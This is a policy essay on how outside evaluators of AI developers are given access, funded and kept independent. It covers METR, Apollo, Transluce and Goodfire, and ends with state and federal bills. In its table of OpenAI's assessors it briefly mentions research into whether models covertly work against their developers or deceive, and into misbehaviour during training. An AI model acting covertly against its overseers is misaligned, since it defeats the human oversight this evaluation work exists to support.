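In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit, were working inside the company. They have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because these evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

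Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the removed information. METR has long had a policy of taking no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits.

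METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of the publication terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

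Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it serves both safety and market share, as the limit on Fable 5 in June did, and readers can't tell how much each mattered. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could check that judgment without revealing secrets to the public.

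Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to let METR stay. Even legal powers don't guarantee independence. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks.

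SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is the outside evaluator closest to Anthropic's biology restrictions, but it has weaker rights than METR. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest of three access tiers, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding these rights after the review. Until they are expanded, SecureBio's silence on a point may not mean it agrees.

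### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and some of the assessors have published their own terms.

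| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; conditions on using what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well | One training run at first; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
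| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch faults such as deception | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. They let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps unverified claims out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI hold up an embarrassing fact that only its employees know. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the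 right to explain such limits publicly essential to the deal.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* reports that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The latter category could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce has some protection because it may disclose whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, will list the access requests that OpenAI declined, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

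In its September principles for assessors, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but much less for a finding that OpenAI broke a promise, since publishing that early wouldn't help an attacker. A fair rule would allow delays only for findings that attackers could use.

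Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to interview staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

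Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors see. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, so it has its own conflict of interest, but the assessors' published terms support much of its complaint. The assessors' four months is a big improvement on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which, the article reports, three outsiders spent six days on site and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three said the agents' work was often wrong or incomplete.

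Employees may still hesitate to talk to an assessor. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may have made the researchers' former colleagues more guarded.

All four agreements mainly cover how OpenAI's models behave during training and internal use. They don't cover whom OpenAI's biology classifier blocks or whether its trusted access programmes favour customers. Even if all four go well, the conflict of interest in OpenAI's misuse restrictions will remain largely unexamined.

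### Who has a stake in whom?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Several current evaluators have ties that this rule either forbids or doesn't address.

Goodfire has ties to both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic. Anthropic put $1 million into Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic's stake could make Goodfire harsher towards OpenAI, though that stake must be very small, and the hope of another offer could make it more lenient. Goodfire's role is the bigger problem, because it helps OpenAI's researchers debug their models, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

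Apollo Research became a for-profit public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said it expected AI safety to become a large market and had raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI agents. It planned to offer them first to leading developers and users of such agents, so OpenAI is an obvious potential customer. Apollo keeps its product team separate from its research and is reserving board seats for independent directors who may put its mission first. Those measures help, but Apollo still has an incentive to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

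Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture involves far more money. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. If Accenture received all of Anthropic's share, it would get about $200 million a year, which is roughly 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion and which it could afford to lose. But the two companies also set up a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to large organisations, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on the model. A very negative evaluation of Claude could hurt Accenture's consulting business, so it is hard to call Accenture independent under Anthropic's own rule.

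OpenAI has invested in two biosecurity firms. In October 2025 its start-up fund joined a $30 million round for Valthos, which builds software to detect biological threats. A month later OpenAI led a $15 million round for Red Queen Bio, which develops defences against AI-enabled biological threats. Both firms could gain customers if people believe that AI makes biology more dangerous.

The tie to Red Queen Bio matters more because the firm also helped evaluate OpenAI's model. In December 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA and Red Queen Bio's scientists carried them out. The best combination of changes made the procedure 79 times more efficient. The result benefits both companies because it advertises GPT-5 to laboratories and suggests a need for biodefence. It may well be correct, and a laboratory with no stake in either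 company could repeat the experiment to check it.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

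- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians measured a random sample of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%, which would leave roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the experiment selecting more honest people. The auditors were licensed, but the fear of losing their licences had not kept them honest under the old system.

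The plants under the new system also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. This modest reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. Because the researchers changed several things at once, they couldn't say exactly how much each change contributed.

#### Which parts would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. It would also work whether the developer wants a high danger rating to justify a restriction or a low one to justify a release.

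Random assignment would be harder for AI testing because only a few organisations can assess a leading model, and they have different skills, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job. With so few testers, a developer could stay friendly with all of them. An administrator could still choose at random among two or three qualified teams for each kind of test, which would stop the developer from picking the friendliest.

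Rechecks would work for questions with a definite answer. A second team can rerun a benchmark or read the same logs, and that prospect should discourage false reports. Suppose a lenient report would win an evaluator another contract worth $1 million. If an administrator rechecks 20% of reports and catches 80% of the false ones it rechecks, a false report has a 16% chance of exposure. The penalty would have to exceed $6.25 million to make lying unprofitable on average. A small evaluator couldn't pay that, so the main deterrent would have to be the threat of losing its licence.

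But no instrument measures uplift the way a probe measures smoke, and specialists can disagree in good faith about whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Paying testers for accuracy on such questions would reward them for agreeing with whoever rechecks their work. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant after a bad report, and a truthful report on an AI developer will change less if nobody has the power to act on it.

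### Remedies inside the company

Disclosing financial stakes costs almost nothing. A developer would list its investments in evaluators and adjacent sectors, and evaluators would list their funders, customers and former employers. Brundage and colleagues want to make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. Disclosure helps outsiders decide which claims to check, but it may not make advice any less biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by having people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers. Advisers who earned more for high guesses inflated their advice more when they disclosed this than when they didn't, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough.

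Recusal keeps people out of decisions in which they have a stake. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. Recusal is also simple to apply to directors' outside interests. For example, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis could answer Anthropic's factual questions about drug research in writing and then leave before the board discusses access for drug companies. But recusal can't deal with a developer's interest in its own success, because many of its employees own shares and someone at the company has to make the decision.

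Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and OpenAI's protocols have a section on them. A long wait would stop evaluators from using an audit to win a job at the company. It would also discourage some of the few people who know how to do the work, so the length should depend on how closely someone worked on the company's case.

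Separating the safeguard team from the people who sell a product or run a drug programme would stop those people from influencing what a classifier blocks. American investment banks accepted a similar separation in 2003, after regulators found that analysts had praised companies whose business the banks wanted. The settlement barred investment bankers from influencing analysts' pay. An AI developer could likewise exclude sales targets from its safeguard team's bonuses and record every request from a product team to change a restriction.

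The wall makes it harder for safeguard staff to learn how customers use the model, which they need to know to reduce false positives. They could get that information through written complaints that auditors can read later. The main weakness is that both teams report to the same chief executive, who can still pressure safeguard staff even if the wall stops their colleagues from doing so.

### Who should decide access and hear appeals?

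An outside panel could take over some decisions about trusted access. The developer would publish its security conditions, and specialists with no stake in the company would decide who meets them. If a programme got 1,000 applications a month and each took a specialist an hour at $200, the panel's fees would be $2.4 million a year, which is very small compared with Anthropic's sales.

Finding suitable panel members is the harder problem. A virologist who understands an application may compete with the applicant for grants, and a panel of professors may favour well-known universities. Panels could reduce both problems by hiding applicants' names during the scientific review and rotating their members. The developer would also need the power to suspend access in an emergency, with a prompt review afterwards.

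Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, offers a partial model for funding testers. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and trustees must agree before one ends early. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still needs Meta to replenish the money. A trust like this protects members from punishment for one unpopular decision better than it protects the whole institution from a gradual loss of funding.

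The same body could hear appeals from people whose accounts the developer has closed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users of social networks can take disputes to certified outside bodies, and the platform generally pays the fees. Those bodies can't impose a binding settlement. An AI appeals body would need stronger powers and members who can examine evidence the banned user isn't allowed to see. It could start with long bans and rejected professional applications, since hearing disputes over every blocked question would be far too expensive.

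### Legal protection for researchers

Many useful tests break a developer's rules. A researcher who tries to get dangerous answers out of a model looks to the developer like a criminal doing the same, and may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Researchers who fear this will run milder tests or test a more tolerant company's models instead.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Developers could let universities or other trusted bodies help decide who qualifies. Brundage and colleagues propose that both governments and developers provide such protection to auditors who follow established practices.

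Protecting researchers who test AI systems would cost developers little money, though some attackers would pretend to be researchers. Registering tests with an outside body before they start would make it harder for attackers to claim afterwards that they were doing research. The protection should cover a laboratory that sends a developer's model harmless questions and publishes how many the classifier blocked, even if the terms of service forbid such testing. It shouldn't cover everything a researcher does with the results, such as publishing instructions for making a pathogen.

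Employees need protection too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. It doesn't clearly protect staff who talk to an outside evaluator, which is the protection that matters most to an embedded assessor's work. Lawmakers could extend the law to cover conversations with evaluators who have a duty of confidentiality, so that employees could speak without leaking secrets to competitors.

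### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose the remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment. Developers would pay mandatory fees, set on a sliding scale, into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto.

A levy of 0.1% on sales looks affordable, and would raise about $46 million a year from Anthropic alone at its rate of sales in the second quarter of 2026. Small developers would need a much lower minimum fee, or the levy would protect the largest companies from new competitors.

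Precedents for industry funding are less reassuring than they look. Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that drug makers pay to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which have helped fund its reviews since 1992. Those fees now cover about two thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs, and critics say this makes it too eager to please the industry. They also cite the board that oversees American financial auditors. Mandatory fees fund that board, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A common fund that assigned AI evaluators would go further than the United States did after its accounting scandals.

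The fund would also face opposition. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a system in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to many securities. Congress replaced it with a study in the final law, and the securities regulator never adopted it. AI developers could also undermine the fund by giving evaluators too little access, so the law would need to guarantee access as well as money. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a neutral arbitrator for such disputes and want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

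### Accredited auditors

Accreditation means an outside body checks whether an evaluator is competent and independent, and can withdraw its approval. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators with cases whose answers the examiners know, sometimes without telling them which cases are tests. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Goodfire's current work for OpenAI would probably break that rule, and Apollo's monitoring tools could raise the same question.

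Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, and four levels of assurance to tell the public how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels aren't feasible yet. An accredited auditor in 2026 could therefore do everything right and still miss evidence that a developer had deliberately hidden.

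Accreditation also takes time and may favour established firms that can afford the paperwork. Standards for a young field could become a checklist that misses important problems, as checks on drug trials missed bias in the conclusions. The people who propose these schemes also have interests of their own. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could get more work from mandatory audits. Kalkar and colleagues, who include staff of other evaluation organisations, want to extend verification beyond leading developers to companies that use AI. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but lawmakers should also consult people who would pay for the audits or rely on them.

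### What the law requires and what Congress is considering

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice promise to use qualified independent evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone suitable. They also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules when they test a released model.

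*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. An evaluator given two days with a chat window could claim to have appropriate access, as could one given two months and the training data.

American states have moved faster than Congress. Kalkar and colleagues list the main state laws and describe the July version of the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the three major proposals before Congress.

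| Law or proposal | Status | What it would do about outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large developers to have annual audits of catastrophic risk from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Let the state approve verification bodies and make AI auditors register, without obliging developers to use the approved bodies |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Starts a voluntary trial with up to five approved verifiers |
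| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Orders a study of whether verification bodies would be useful |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill in Congress | The July version required assessments by licensed bodies every six months; the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Would require approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Would put government evaluators inside AI companies |

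Illinois has the firmest rule, requiring auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law names no body to decide who qualifies. Someone will have to decide whether an auditor that earns most of its income from AI companies meets the test. Connecticut gives verified companies support for their defence in civil lawsuits, which could encourage them to seek the most lenient approved verifier.

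All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would change evaluators' incentives most, because it would put government employees in developers' offices, and the developers couldn't dismiss them. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. For now, American developers' main federal commitment to outside assessment is a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

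Developers are also trying to influence the rules. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic floated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Such a high threshold can be justified when the remedy is blocking a whole model, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a company must explain its restrictions or grant an appeal.

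The Illinois audits and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both focus on catastrophic risk. An auditor with that mandate will look mainly for safeguards that are too weak, and could approve a restriction that blocks competitors for no good reason. To address the conflicts of interest in misuse restrictions, lawmakers would also have to tell auditors to examine false positives, exemptions and access decisions.

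### Governments have interests too

Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees, and the law can require developers to give them access. But the government may also be a developer's customer, promote its own industry, or use the capabilities it is supposed to restrict. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions, which shows that a government may retaliate when a safeguard obstructs it. An evaluator who answers to the same president as the Pentagon could come under pressure to call an inconvenient developer dangerous or a helpful one safe.

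The US Commerce Department already both promotes American companies and tests their foreign rivals. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from China's DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and the commerce secretary used the report to proclaim American dominance in AI. The tests may have been accurate, but the department had a conflict of interest. Britain has a milder version of this problem because its AI Security Institute belongs to the government department that signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, partly to attract investment.

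Testers who are independent of developers also need some independence from ministers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that approves evaluators need not be part of the government, and that separating it could protect it from political changes and limits on public salaries. Fixed terms for its leaders and a duty to publish its methods would help. Courts should be able to review an order to withdraw a model. A government that wants to buy or use a model should leave the evaluation to people outside the purchasing agency.

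Evaluators in different countries can also check one another. An American agency may be tempted to rate American models too favorably and a European one to rate them too harshly, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason. This only works if both agencies can test the model, and the US order in June kept Mythos from the EU's cybersecurity agency.
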